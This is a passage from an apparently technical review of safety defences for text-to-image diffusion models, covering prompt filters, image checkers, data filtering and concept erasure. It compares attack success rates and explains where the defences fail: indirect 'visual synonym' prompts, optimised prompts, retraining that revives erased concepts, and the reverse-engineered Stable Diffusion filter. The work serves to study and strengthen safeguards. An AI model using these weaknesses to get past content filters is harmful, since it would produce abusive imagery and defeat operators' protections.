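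The 1% rule has its own weakness because it compares each token with the others in the same prompt. If the unsafe meaning is spread evenly over the sentence, no token stands out and SAFREE may flag nothing. In a harmless sentence, one token can exceed the average by chance.

Two further steps limit the damage. SAFREE uses the altered embeddings only for some of the denoising steps, and the number depends on how far the projection moved the prompt:

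$$t' = 10\cdot\text{sigmoid}\bigl(1-\cos(p,\,p_{\text{proj}})\bigr)$$

This gives 5 when the projection changes nothing and about 7 when the old and new embeddings are at right angles. In the last step, SAFREE dampens some of the coarse features that the altered prompt has strengthened in the half-formed image.

Yoon and colleagues report that SAFREE cut the attack success rate for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 83% to 11% on Ring-A-Bell and from 96% to 59% on MMA-Diffusion. Huang and colleagues tested the same method on the same model and measured 77% on Ring-A-Bell and 38% on MMA-Diffusion. They generated their own Ring-A-Bell prompts, and the two teams may also have counted different body parts, but the gap is too big to treat either team's figures as a property of the method. On visual synonyms, Huang and colleagues measured 44% for nudity and 8% for violence, a similar pattern to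 SafeGuider's.

SAFREE also works on text-to-video models, where Yoon and colleagues tested more kinds of harm. On one such model, ZeroScope, the share of unsafe sexual videos fell from 52% to 18%, while the share of racist videos fell only from 73% to 58%. A few phrases may describe pornography well enough for this kind of filter, but racism in a picture often depends on who is shown doing what, which is harder to express as a direction in embedding space.

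### Checkers that look at the finished picture

One objection to the whole argument is that an operator can check the image instead of the prompt. A classifier that recognises blood should react to red paint that looks like blood, whatever the user typed.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a checker of this kind. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its design from the public code because the developers had not documented it. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into an embedding. The checker compares this embedding with 17 fixed vectors and blacks out the picture if its similarity to any of them exceeds that vector's threshold. Three more vectors stand for "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to one of these, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds.

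The 17 vectors are CLIP embeddings of text, so the developers specified the unsafe concepts in words even though the checker examines pictures. This works because CLIP places a picture near its caption. The developers published the vectors but not the words, and told Rando and colleagues that this was to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sexual content, and the three special care concepts stand for depictions of children.

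Rando and colleagues found that the checker did not stop violent or gory pictures, even when the prompt asked for them openly. The checker examines the image itself, but violence is not on its list of unsafe concepts. The special care concepts don't help, because they only tighten the checks for sexual content.

The checker also blocked harmless images, including 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. It blocked none when the researchers replaced his name in the prompt with Joe Biden's, Penelope Cruz's, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happens to place pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts.

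The objection is strong, however, for indirect descriptions of a listed concept, and the way Huang and colleagues measure success makes it stronger. They count a nudity attack as successful only if NudeNet flags the resulting picture. An operator who ran NudeNet on every finished picture, with the same labels and threshold, would withhold every picture counted as a success, and the measured success rate would be zero. Huang and colleagues include no filter on finished pictures among their sixteen comparison defences, so they do not test the most direct answer to the problem they describe.

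That zero would overstate the filter's success, because the same program would both filter and score the pictures. People looking at the pictures would probably find some that NudeNet had missed. The operator would also withhold many harmless pictures, because the nine labels include bellies, feet and armpits. A usable product would need a narrower set of labels or a better classifier, and a different detector or human judges would have to measure its success against visual synonyms. Still, a checker of this kind could in principle catch a visual synonym, because the picture must by definition resemble the unsafe concept.

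### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove unsafe pictures before training, so that the model has fewer of them to learn from. Rando and colleagues argue that curating the training set is likely to be much more effective than any filter on the output. Like an image checker, this approach doesn't depend on how a user words a prompt. But someone still has to decide in advance what counts as unsafe, so that a classifier can pick out the pictures to remove. A developer who later thinks of another category has to filter the data and train the model again.

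Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 and 2.1 allow a rough comparison, because Qi and colleagues describe dataset filtering as the safety measure in version 2.1, and version 1.4 lacked it. In Huang and colleagues' nudity tests with visual synonyms, 98% of the pictures from version 1.4 were flagged (about 87 of 89), compared with 54% from version 2.1 (about 48 of 89).

The filter probably helped, but the two models also differ in other ways. Huang and colleagues describe version 2.1 as a larger model with architectural differences. It also uses a different text encoder, so the image network receives different numbers for the same sentence.

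The results for violence give some idea of how much those other differences matter, because the filter was aimed at sexual content:

| Test set | Nudity, 1.4 | Nudity, 2.1 | Violence, 1.4 | Violence, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 45% | 33% | 13% | 12% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 94% | 82% | 49% | 22% |
| Visual synonyms | 98% | 54% | 65% | 51% |

On visual synonyms, violence fell by 14 percentage points without a filter directed at it. The filter would account for about 30 points of the 44-point fall in nudity if the other changes affected nudity and violence equally, but there is no good reason to assume they did. On Ring-A-Bell, violence fell by 27 points and nudity by only 12, whereas a filter on sexual content would be expected to reduce nudity more. Optimised prompts often exploit the quirks of a particular text encoder, so the change of encoder may explain much of the fall on Ring-A-Bell.

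The remaining 54% is also hard to interpret, because a pornography filter would leave in the training data much of what NudeNet flags, such as images of people on a beach. A fair test would be to train the same architecture with and without the filter, and score both models using labels that match the filter's definition of unsafe.

### How a current product combines the layers

Companies that run a model on their own servers can combine these methods. Liu and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 used blocklists, language-model processing of the prompt and classification of the image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a more elaborate arrangement. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists a newer card, for version 2.6.

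Classifiers first reduce the amount of harmful or sensitive material in the training data. When a user makes a request, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image model. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies and the intent behind a prompt, then checks the text and any pictures the user has uploaded. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

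OpenAI defines the unsafe concepts for these checks mainly through written policy. A written policy covers more than 17 vectors or 145 words because it can describe circumstances and exceptions, and a model that reasons about intent can apply it to cases nobody listed. It's also easier to extend. For biological risks, OpenAI adapted an existing policy for text and had the same reasoning model apply it to all inputs and outputs of the image system.

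OpenAI tested the complete system with prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models behind the product, 1.09% of the prompts led to an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. The results differ a good deal between categories:

| Category | Safe picture generated | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
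| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The filters stopped nearly all the sexual prompts that didn't produce unsafe pictures, while most prompts for violence produced a picture that OpenAI's system judged safe. "Wrongdoing", the vaguest category in the table, had the highest rate of unsafe pictures. This is consistent with the idea that harms are harder to stop when they are harder to specify, but the rates are all low, and OpenAI warns that the number of prompts varies between categories and that its automatic labels may contain errors.

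These figures are much lower than those academic teams report for unprotected Stable Diffusion, but the two can't be compared directly. OpenAI wrote the prompts, chose the policies and ran the evaluation. It doesn't break down the results by whether a prompt named the unsafe concept or only described it, so the 1.09% figure is weak evidence about visual synonyms. The test also covers only the categories that OpenAI tracks. A catch-all category includes some rarer cases, such as religious figures and fabricated pictures of real people, but a kind of harm that OpenAI had never considered would appear in neither the policy nor the score. OpenAI says it has moved from matching requests against a taxonomy towards evaluating the risk of real harm from the output. This should help with unanticipated harms, but the card includes no measurement of how much.

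Filters like these work only if an operator installs and enforces them. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people in response to openly worded requests. In July, the non-profit AI Forensics tested nine image-editing models and found that openly worded requests succeeded on seven of them. A prompt filter could have recognised these requests, so the failures had more to do with what the operators chose to block, or how well they enforced it, than with the limits of defences built around named concepts.

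This makes the argument of Huang and colleagues less urgent for the products that failed. A user has no reason to look for a visual synonym while the plain request works, and a defence against visual synonyms would do little for an operator who hasn't yet dealt with the plain request. This doesn't refute their argument, which concerns operators who do try to block a concept but miss its indirect forms.

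## Editing a named concept out of the model

Concept editing changes what the model draws, whereas filters leave the model itself unchanged. The main methods act on the sampling process, the denoiser's weights or the text encoder. Each uses a formula with one term that the defender must fill in with the unsafe concept.

### Steering away from a concept during sampling

Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, the defence of Schramowski and colleagues, changes no weights. It adds a term to classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, besides the usual predictions for an empty caption and the user's prompt $c$, the network makes a third for a safety text $S$ that names what the picture should avoid. The program combines them:

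$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)-\mu\,\bigl(\epsilon(z_t,S)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The weight $\mu$ is calculated separately for each entry of the latent. It is zero where the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for the safety text by more than a set threshold. In the earlier example, the network predicted 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, and a guidance scale of 7.5 gave a result of 0.95. If the prediction for the safety text is 0.28 and $\mu$ is 1, the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.35, which removes most of the shift towards the prompt.

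SLD specifies the unsafe concept only through $S$, but the network computes its prediction for $S$ from the partly denoised image as well as the text. SLD can therefore respond to an unsafe image even when the prompt names nothing unsafe.

The choice of words for $S$ matters a good deal. SLD's own safety text has 20 terms, including "hate", "blood" and "vandalism". *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as *EIUP*, tested SLD's strongest setting with those terms and with a list the team had written. SLD removed 63% of unsafe pictures with its own terms and 90% with the team's. The team's list covered the five themes it was scoring and included "horror" and the names of four politicians, which SLD's list lacks. Disturbing pictures were the largest group in the test, so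 part of the gap probably comes from harms that SLD's list left out.

### Making the change permanent

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, uses similar arithmetic to retrain the denoiser. A frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, supplies the target, and training moves the edited network's prediction for the concept $c$ towards it:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\ \leftarrow\ \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

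With the same numbers and $\eta=1$, the edited network learns to predict 0.10 for the concept instead of 0.30, so the concept's name now pushes the image away from what that name used to produce. ESD needs only the name and no training images, because the original model provides everything else.

Training computes this target only for $c$. It does not use a prompt for spilled red paint, so the model's response to that prompt changes only because the same weights process both prompts.

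How far the change spreads depends partly on which weights ESD retrains. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, while ESD-u retrains other parts of the denoiser, which act on the image regardless of the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that ESD-u removed more sexual content (69% against 48%) and ESD-x removed more violence (41% against 14%), so neither version is better in general.

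### Rewriting the cross-attention weights

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, skips training and solves for new weights directly. As Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, it replaces the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn the prompt's embeddings into keys and values. For each matrix, the new version $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

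$E$ is a list of embeddings to edit and $P$ a list to preserve. The defender chooses $v_i^*$, the output that an edited concept should give from now on. For nudity, $v_i^*$ is the output for an empty prompt, so that the word has roughly the effect of typing nothing. The best $W$ has an exact formula, and computing it takes less than a minute:

$$W=\Bigl(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

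The unsafe concept enters as $c_i$, the embedding of a text that the defender wrote.

A version with two dimensions shows what this does to a prompt nobody listed. Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The named concept is (1, 0), and the defender wants it to become (0, 0). The concept to preserve is (0, 1). The formula gives

$$W=\left[\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right]\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

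The edit removes the named concept and leaves the preserved one unchanged. It moves an indirect description from (0.2, 0.98) to (0, 0.98), so the description keeps 98% of its length. Like SAFREE's projection, the edit removes only the part of a prompt's embedding shared with the name.

The real method maps the concept to the output for an empty prompt instead of to zero, but this makes little difference here. If the output for an empty prompt is (0.1, 0.3), the indirect description maps to (0.02, 1.04).

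Overlap between the two lists matters more. Suppose the defender preserves a neighbouring concept at (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The formula then gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the indirect description becomes (0.74, 0.98). Its unsafe coordinate has risen from 0.2 to 0.74, because the only way to keep the neighbour intact is to rebuild its unsafe part from the other coordinate.

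The toy is much simpler than the real model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 768 numbers per token, each token's embedding depends on the words before it, and UCE edits matrices in many layers. With long lists, $W$ is a compromise that satisfies none of the requirements exactly. The toy's coordinates also describe only text, while the resemblance between red paint and blood arises in the denoiser, most of which UCE does not change.

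A defender could try to cover indirect descriptions by adding them to $E$, but erasing too many concepts degrades the images the model produces for unrelated prompts. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles at once, the CLIP score for everyday captions fell only from 31.3 to 30.1. With 500 artists, it fell to 21.1, and FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4.

### Retraining the text encoder

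Other methods change the embeddings the denoiser receives, not the denoiser itself. Safe-CLIP retrains CLIP on a large set of matched safe and unsafe captions and pictures to move an unsafe caption's embedding towards that of its safe counterpart.

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, use 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts but don't pair them. Writing $\tau$ for the original encoder and $\tau_s$ for the new one, they minimise

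$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\,\lVert\tau_s(p)-\tau(p)\rVert+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\,\bigl|\cos\bigl(\tau_s(p),\tau(p)\bigr)\bigr|$$

with $\lambda=0.2$. The first part keeps safe prompts where they were. The second turns each unsafe prompt until it is at right angles to its old position, wherever that happens to be. The team chose an angle because direction seems to matter more than length. In a separate experiment, rotating the embeddings of unsafe prompts removed 99.3% of the nude body parts that NudeNet detected, while lengthening the embeddings by an equally large change removed 35.7%.

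The first part of the formula trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of harmless prompts in place. Visual synonyms have embeddings close to those of harmless prompts, so this objective may keep them in place too.

AdvUnlearn applies ESD's loss to the text encoder and adds a search. Xie and colleagues describe it as two nested problems. The inner one looks for an altered prompt $c'$ that still makes the current model draw the concept. The outer one then trains the encoder weights $\theta$ to block it:

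$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c')+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{c\,\in\,\text{retain}}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c)\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the model's old behaviour on a list of other prompts. After each round, the search starts again on the updated model. The concept's name is still the starting point, but the model also trains on phrases that no person chose.

The newest of these methods gets by with far fewer examples. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, had a language model write 50 sexually explicit prompts and five harmless anchors for each, making 250 pairs. One pair matches a topless woman in a garden with a woman in a summer dress in a garden. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from a token's embedding whether the prompt was explicit. The encoder learns to fool it by minimising

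$$\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\text{mean}_t\bigl[-\log(1-D(h_t^c))\bigr]+\lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\text{mean}_t\bigl[1-\cos(h_t^a,h_{t,0}^a)\bigr]$$

$D(h_t^c)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that token $t$ comes from an explicit prompt. The first term is 2.30 when the discriminator is 90% sure and 0.69 when it can only guess. The second term keeps the anchor's embeddings $h_t^a$ close to the originals $h_{t,0}^a$.

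TEA comes with a mathematical bound. Let $R_c$ be the risk that the edited model draws the concept for prompts that used to produce it, and $R_{\neg c}$ the same risk for harmless prompts. Then

$$R_c\le R_{\neg c}+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$$

where $d_{\mathcal H}$ measures how well a classifier can separate the two groups by their embeddings. A prompt for red paint that produces nudity or blood belongs to the first group by its effect, so in principle the bound covers it. In practice, training brings together only the kinds of prompt in the sample, and the bound gives no assurance about kinds that nobody sampled.

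In one experiment with TEA, Farashah and colleagues marked the words that expressed the concept in each training prompt and retrained the text encoder on those words alone. The average attack success rate on three sets of optimised prompts rose from 1.1% to 11.8%. They attribute the increase to the encoder's attention, which spreads the concept's meaning to later words. They also note that a sentence can convey a concept without using a specific word for it.

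Farashah and colleagues compared most of these methods on nudity, using the same three sets of prompts. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an attack success rate of 93%.

| Method | What it changes | How the defender specifies the concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, strong setting | Each denoising step | Safety text | 82% |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | Matched safe and unsafe examples | 56% |
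| UCE | $W_K$ and $W_V$ | Embedding of the name | 43% |
| ESD | Denoiser weights | Name | 33% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Name, plus prompts found by search | 1.4% |
| TEA | Text encoder | 250 pairs of prompts | 1.1% |

Safe-CLIP had far more examples than TEA and did much worse, so the number of examples doesn't explain these results. The test favours methods that act on embeddings, because that is where optimised prompts usually carry the concept.

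### Avoiding a concept or losing it

An edited model that no longer draws a concept on request may still be able to draw it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways an edit could work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit steers the prompt away from the concept, but the model keeps the ability to draw it. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the prompt. Under avoidance, an indirect description can still produce the concept if the edit fails to redirect it.

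The tests applied seven methods to ten objects and three art styles. The methods included UCE and both versions of ESD. RECE repeats a UCE-like edit on embeddings that bring the concept back, and STEREO combines a search for prompts that bring it back with further training. The last two, gradient ascent and task vectors, change the weights to make pictures of the concept less likely.

The team used four kinds of probe. It searched for inputs that bring the concept back. It gave the edited model visual context, either a picture with a part missing or an image the original model had begun. It added random noise during generation so that the process could move further from its usual path. It also tracked what the model drew in place of the concept as the edit grew stronger.

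The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, as a percentage, with accuracy on unrelated concepts in the last column.

| Method | Concept named | Learned input | Image begun by original model | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
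| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work when the prompt names the concept, but the other probes show that UCE, ESD and RECE left much of the model's ability to generate it intact. The methods that removed more of this ability also did more damage to unrelated concepts.

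The fourth column of the table is perhaps the most relevant to visual synonyms. In that test, the original model ran only the first 5 of the 50 denoising steps, and the edited model ran the rest. The model edited with UCE still produced the concept 42.7% of the time, so a few steps towards the concept were often enough. A harmless description of something that looks similar might have the same effect, but this is a guess, since the test started the picture with the original model and not with a different prompt.

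Results are harder to interpret when the model fills in a missing part of a picture, because the classifier was run on the whole picture, including the part the model had been given. It recognised the concept in 62 to 69% of pictures completed by edited models, against 78% for the unedited model. A separate score for the filled area alone fell from 29.5 to between 22.7 and 26.9.

Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to replace the concept with one nearby alternative, such as a similar object, while ESD produced more varied pictures. This fits the distinction, although the methods don't fit neatly into the categories. STEREO resisted most probes, but the concept returned in 21.2% of pictures when the original model ran 10 steps instead of 5.

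None of the 13 concepts was unsafe, and Lu and colleagues say their study did not cover abstract ideas such as violence. Destroying a model's ability to draw a golf ball is also a narrower task than destroying its ability to draw blood, which would probably leave it unable to draw red paint too.

### Whether further training brings the concept back

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether a little further training would restore what ESD and UCE had removed. They used ten objects and two kinds of retraining, each taking a few minutes. A classifier recognised the objects in 74.9% of the original model's pictures.

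| Edit | After the edit | After one kind of retraining | After the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppress concepts without eliminating them, but retraining can also teach a model something new. For five artists' styles, one kind of retraining raised the average similarity score of ESD-edited models to 0.67, about three times the unedited model's 0.22. Recovering an old ability can't explain a score well above the original. Separating relearning from new learning would require a comparison with a model that had never learned the concept, and they report none.

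The result matters most for models that people can download, because retraining requires access to the weights. An edit that retraining can reverse could still block every indirect description from someone who can only type prompts into a company's website.

### Explicit and implicit prompts

The assessment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing whether an edit works on prompts that don't spell out the concept. It covers 11 editing methods in 14 variants, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts came from I2P, the image board 4chan, the picture site Lexica and a set built from a template. The team generated about 8,000 pictures with the unedited model, labelled them by hand, and kept the prompts that had produced unsafe ones. It classed prompts with a Perspective API toxicity score of 0.5 or more as "explicit" and the rest as "implicit".

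The team then used each method to try to erase its full list of unsafe content, working from either words or 200 pictures per theme. An automatic classifier labelled the new pictures as safe or unsafe. The first column of numbers gives the reduction in unsafe pictures over all prompts. The other two give the share of originally unsafe pictures that became safe.

| Method | Learns the concept from | All prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
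|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, strongest setting | Words | 90% | 95.0% | 90.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | Words | 71% | 80.0% | 83.4% |
| SalUn | Pictures | 52% | 83.3% | 70.3% |
| MACE | Pictures | 36% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| UCE | Words | 30% | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| ESD-u | Words | 12% | 46.5% | 37.2% |
| ESD-x | Words | 11% | 42.2% | 34.3% |
| SPM | Words | 5% | 31.3% | 29.7% |
| FMN | Pictures | 1% | 29.1% | 30.1% |

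The average score across all 14 variants was 60% for explicit prompts and 57% for implicit ones, a small difference. Five variants did better on implicit prompts, including two settings of SLD that the paper's discussion leaves out. Methods that learn from pictures had no general advantage, with an average drop of about four points, compared with about three for methods that use words.

The last two columns make the weakest methods look more effective than they are. FMN reduced unsafe pictures by only 1% overall, yet it scores about 30% on both kinds of prompt. People chose the original unsafe pictures, but a program judged the new ones, so some pictures would probably have counted as safe even if the model had not been edited. A score near 30% may mean almost no effect. If so, ESD's fall from 46.5% to 37.2% is a serious loss.

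These results are only weak evidence against the premise that what a defence learns from a named concept doesn't carry over. "Implicit" here means only that the wording isn't very toxic, so the group can include prompts that name the concept. The two groups also differ in source and length. Going by the published shares, roughly 375 of the about 460 pictures in the explicit group come from 4chan sentences, which average eight tokens. The implicit prompts come from the other three sources and are about twice as long. A fair comparison would have used prompts that differed only in whether they named the concept.

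A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of carry-over. Chen and colleagues gave SLD one keyword at a time and checked which others it suppressed. "Nudity" covered "sex" and "genitalia", and "violence" covered "fight", "weapons" and "blood". Shorter lists of these general words removed about as much as longer lists. The team found no general word that covered politicians, so they had to list each name. Carry-over seems to work when the concepts look alike or have similar meanings, but not when they are a collection of individuals.

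### Whether adversarial training widens the edit

People who build these methods can reply that an edit can block more than the name it was given. Adversarial training starts from that name, searches for other ways to generate the concept, and blocks those too.

AdvUnlearn's results partly support this. In the assessment, it did slightly better on implicit prompts than on explicit ones, and far better than ESD, whose loss it borrows. On optimised prompts for sexual content, it removed 92% of unsafe pictures, while ESD-u removed 44% and ESD-x 11%. But AdvUnlearn also edits the text encoder, which ESD does not, so its search for attack prompts may not fully explain the difference. TEA edits the text encoder without such a search and does about as well. Safe-CLIP also edits the text encoder but does much worse, so the choice of which part to edit can't fully explain the results either.

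The protection also seems to depend on the kind of search used in training. RECE extends UCE by repeatedly editing the model against embeddings that revive the concept. In tests by Lu and colleagues, this cut the success rate of one automated attack from 26.8% to 7.2%. Against a second attack, which learns a new embedding, the rate fell only from 71.2% to 58.2%.

AdvUnlearn has a similar weakness with ordinary language. Hu and colleagues found that it removed 99.7% of detected nude body parts on Ring-A-Bell's optimised prompts but only 88.8% on short, machine-generated captions of sexual images. Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for sexual content, with 92% removed on optimised prompts and 73% on their four sets of ordinary prompts. They suggest that AdvUnlearn may have overfitted to the prompts its search produces.

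That would make sense, because the search selects text that makes the edited model behave as the original did when someone named the concept. Garbled strings can do this, and the search doesn't favour readable text such as a sentence about spilled paint.

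## Locating and pruning the parts that produce a concept

ESD and UCE change weights without first identifying which ones produce the concept. Localisation methods first look for the parts of the model that produce it. If a small set of neurons, attention heads or internal features produces nudity, a defender can disable that set and leave the rest of the model unchanged, and the wording of a prompt should then matter less.

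The defender usually starts by writing prompts that contain the concept and matched prompts that differ only in leaving it out. A program runs both sets through the model and records how strongly each part of the model responds. It then disables the parts whose responses differ most between the two sets. The matched prompts are meant to keep the program from disabling parts that the model needs to draw any person. The defender still has to name the concept to write the first set of prompts.

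### How ConceptPrune scores weights

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, apply this procedure to Stable Diffusion 1.5. For nudity, they pair "a photo of a naked [person]" with "a photo of a [person]", filling the blank from a list of words for people. The images for both prompts in a pair start from the same random noise.

The method looks at the U-Net's feed-forward layers, which process each location of the half-formed image separately. Each layer turns the vector at a location into a list of activations $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get its output. ConceptPrune removes entries from $W$. The entry $W_{ij}$ connects activation $j$ to output $i$, and its score for a set of prompts $P$ is

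$$S_{ij}(P)=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert h_j(P)\rVert_2$$

The second factor is the overall size of activation $j$ across all the prompts and image locations. A connection scores highly if its weight is large and the activation feeding it is often strong. The formula comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models by deleting the weights with the lowest scores, whereas ConceptPrune deletes weights with high scores.

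At each denoising step, ConceptPrune counts a weight as a "skilled neuron" if its score with the "naked" prompts is in the top 1% of its row in $W$ and higher than its score with the neutral prompts. Suppose a weight is −0.5, and its input activation has a size of 8 with the "naked" prompts and 2 with the neutral ones. Its scores are 0.5 × 8 = 4 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so ConceptPrune removes it if 4 is in the top 1% of its row.

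The comparison with neutral prompts is a weak test. The weight is the same on both sides, so the condition only requires the activation to be larger with the "naked" prompts, by any amount. An activation of 8.1 against 8.0 would pass, although a connection like that probably contributes about as much to images of clothed people.

Chavhan and colleagues collect the weights that qualify during roughly the first nine of 50 denoising steps and permanently set them to zero. Across the concepts they tested, this removed less than 3% of the weights in the matrices they considered, or about 0.12% of the model's weights. They use "neurons" to mean individual connections, so these percentages count connections rather than neurons in the usual sense.

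### Saliency masks and component attribution

SalUn chooses weights by their gradients. The defender supplies examples of the concept to forget, and the program calculates how much a small change in each weight would affect a forgetting loss $L_f$. It marks weight $\theta_i$ if

$$\left|\frac{\partial L_f}{\partial\theta_i}\right|\ge\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold. SalUn then retrains the marked weights and leaves the others fixed. This makes it a mixture of localisation and concept editing, since the marked weights get new values instead of being set to zero.

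CAD, short for component attribution for diffusion models, estimates how much removing a given component would weaken a concept. Some components can have negative scores, meaning that removing them would strengthen the concept. Activation differences alone can't show this, because a component may respond strongly to a concept while suppressing it. The defender still has to specify a concept before CAD can score any components.

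### Splitting activations into features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and silencing it affects all of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i f_i,\qquad\text{with at most }k\text{ of the }z_i\text{ different from zero}$$

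Each $f_i$ is a feature, a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, $z_i$ is the strength of that feature in $x$, and $b$ is a constant vector. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a rabbit's ears.

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, train autoencoders on the output of cross-attention blocks in the U-Net. Their vectors have 1,280 entries, the dictionary has 20,480 features, and about 32 are active at each location. To find the features for a concept $c$ at step $t$, they compare data with the concept, $D_c$, and data without it, $D_{\neg c}$:

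$$\text{score}(i,t,c)=\frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,D_c)}-\frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation of a feature. If a feature makes up 4% of all activation in pictures of butterflies and 0.1% in other pictures, its score is 0.039. While the model generates an image, SAeUron multiplies the top-scoring features by a negative number whenever they are more active than average. It needs only one feature per step for an art style and about two for an object.

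Interpret-then-Deactivate, from Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, puts the autoencoder in the text encoder instead. For nudity, the defender supplies four keywords: "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". The program lists the strongest features for each keyword and crosses out any that are also among the strongest for a concept on a list to keep:

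$$\hat F_{\text{target}}=F_{\text{target}}\setminus\bigcup_{r\,\in\,\text{keep}}F_r$$

If "naked" has features 3, 8 and 15, and "person" has features 8 and 20, the program deactivates only 3 and 15. This protects pictures of people, but a prompt that suggests nudity mainly through feature 8 passes unchanged. Tian and colleagues say erasure should cover synonyms as well as the exact wording. That is plausible for words with similar embeddings but less likely for visual synonyms, because the method changes only the text embedding.

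SAeUron's autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that this can spread one concept over several features, so it labels concepts during training to give each one a single neuron. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lets a concept use several features but trains the autoencoder to keep the patterns for different concepts apart. Both methods require someone to name the concepts earlier than SAeUron does, while the autoencoder is learning its features.

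The choice of training prompts matters even when an autoencoder is trained without labels. Cywiński and Deja trained one on 25 of the 50 styles in a benchmark, then used it to remove all 50. It removed the styles it was trained on in 99.8% of pictures and the other styles in 51.0%. Removing a style that wasn't in the training set also damaged the remaining styles, whose accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 99.2% when the removed style was in the set. The researchers had examples of every style when they scored the features, so the autoencoder probably had no separate feature for many of the styles left out of its training. An operator who discovers a new category of harm might therefore have to retrain the autoencoder, not just write new prompts.

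### A four-neuron example

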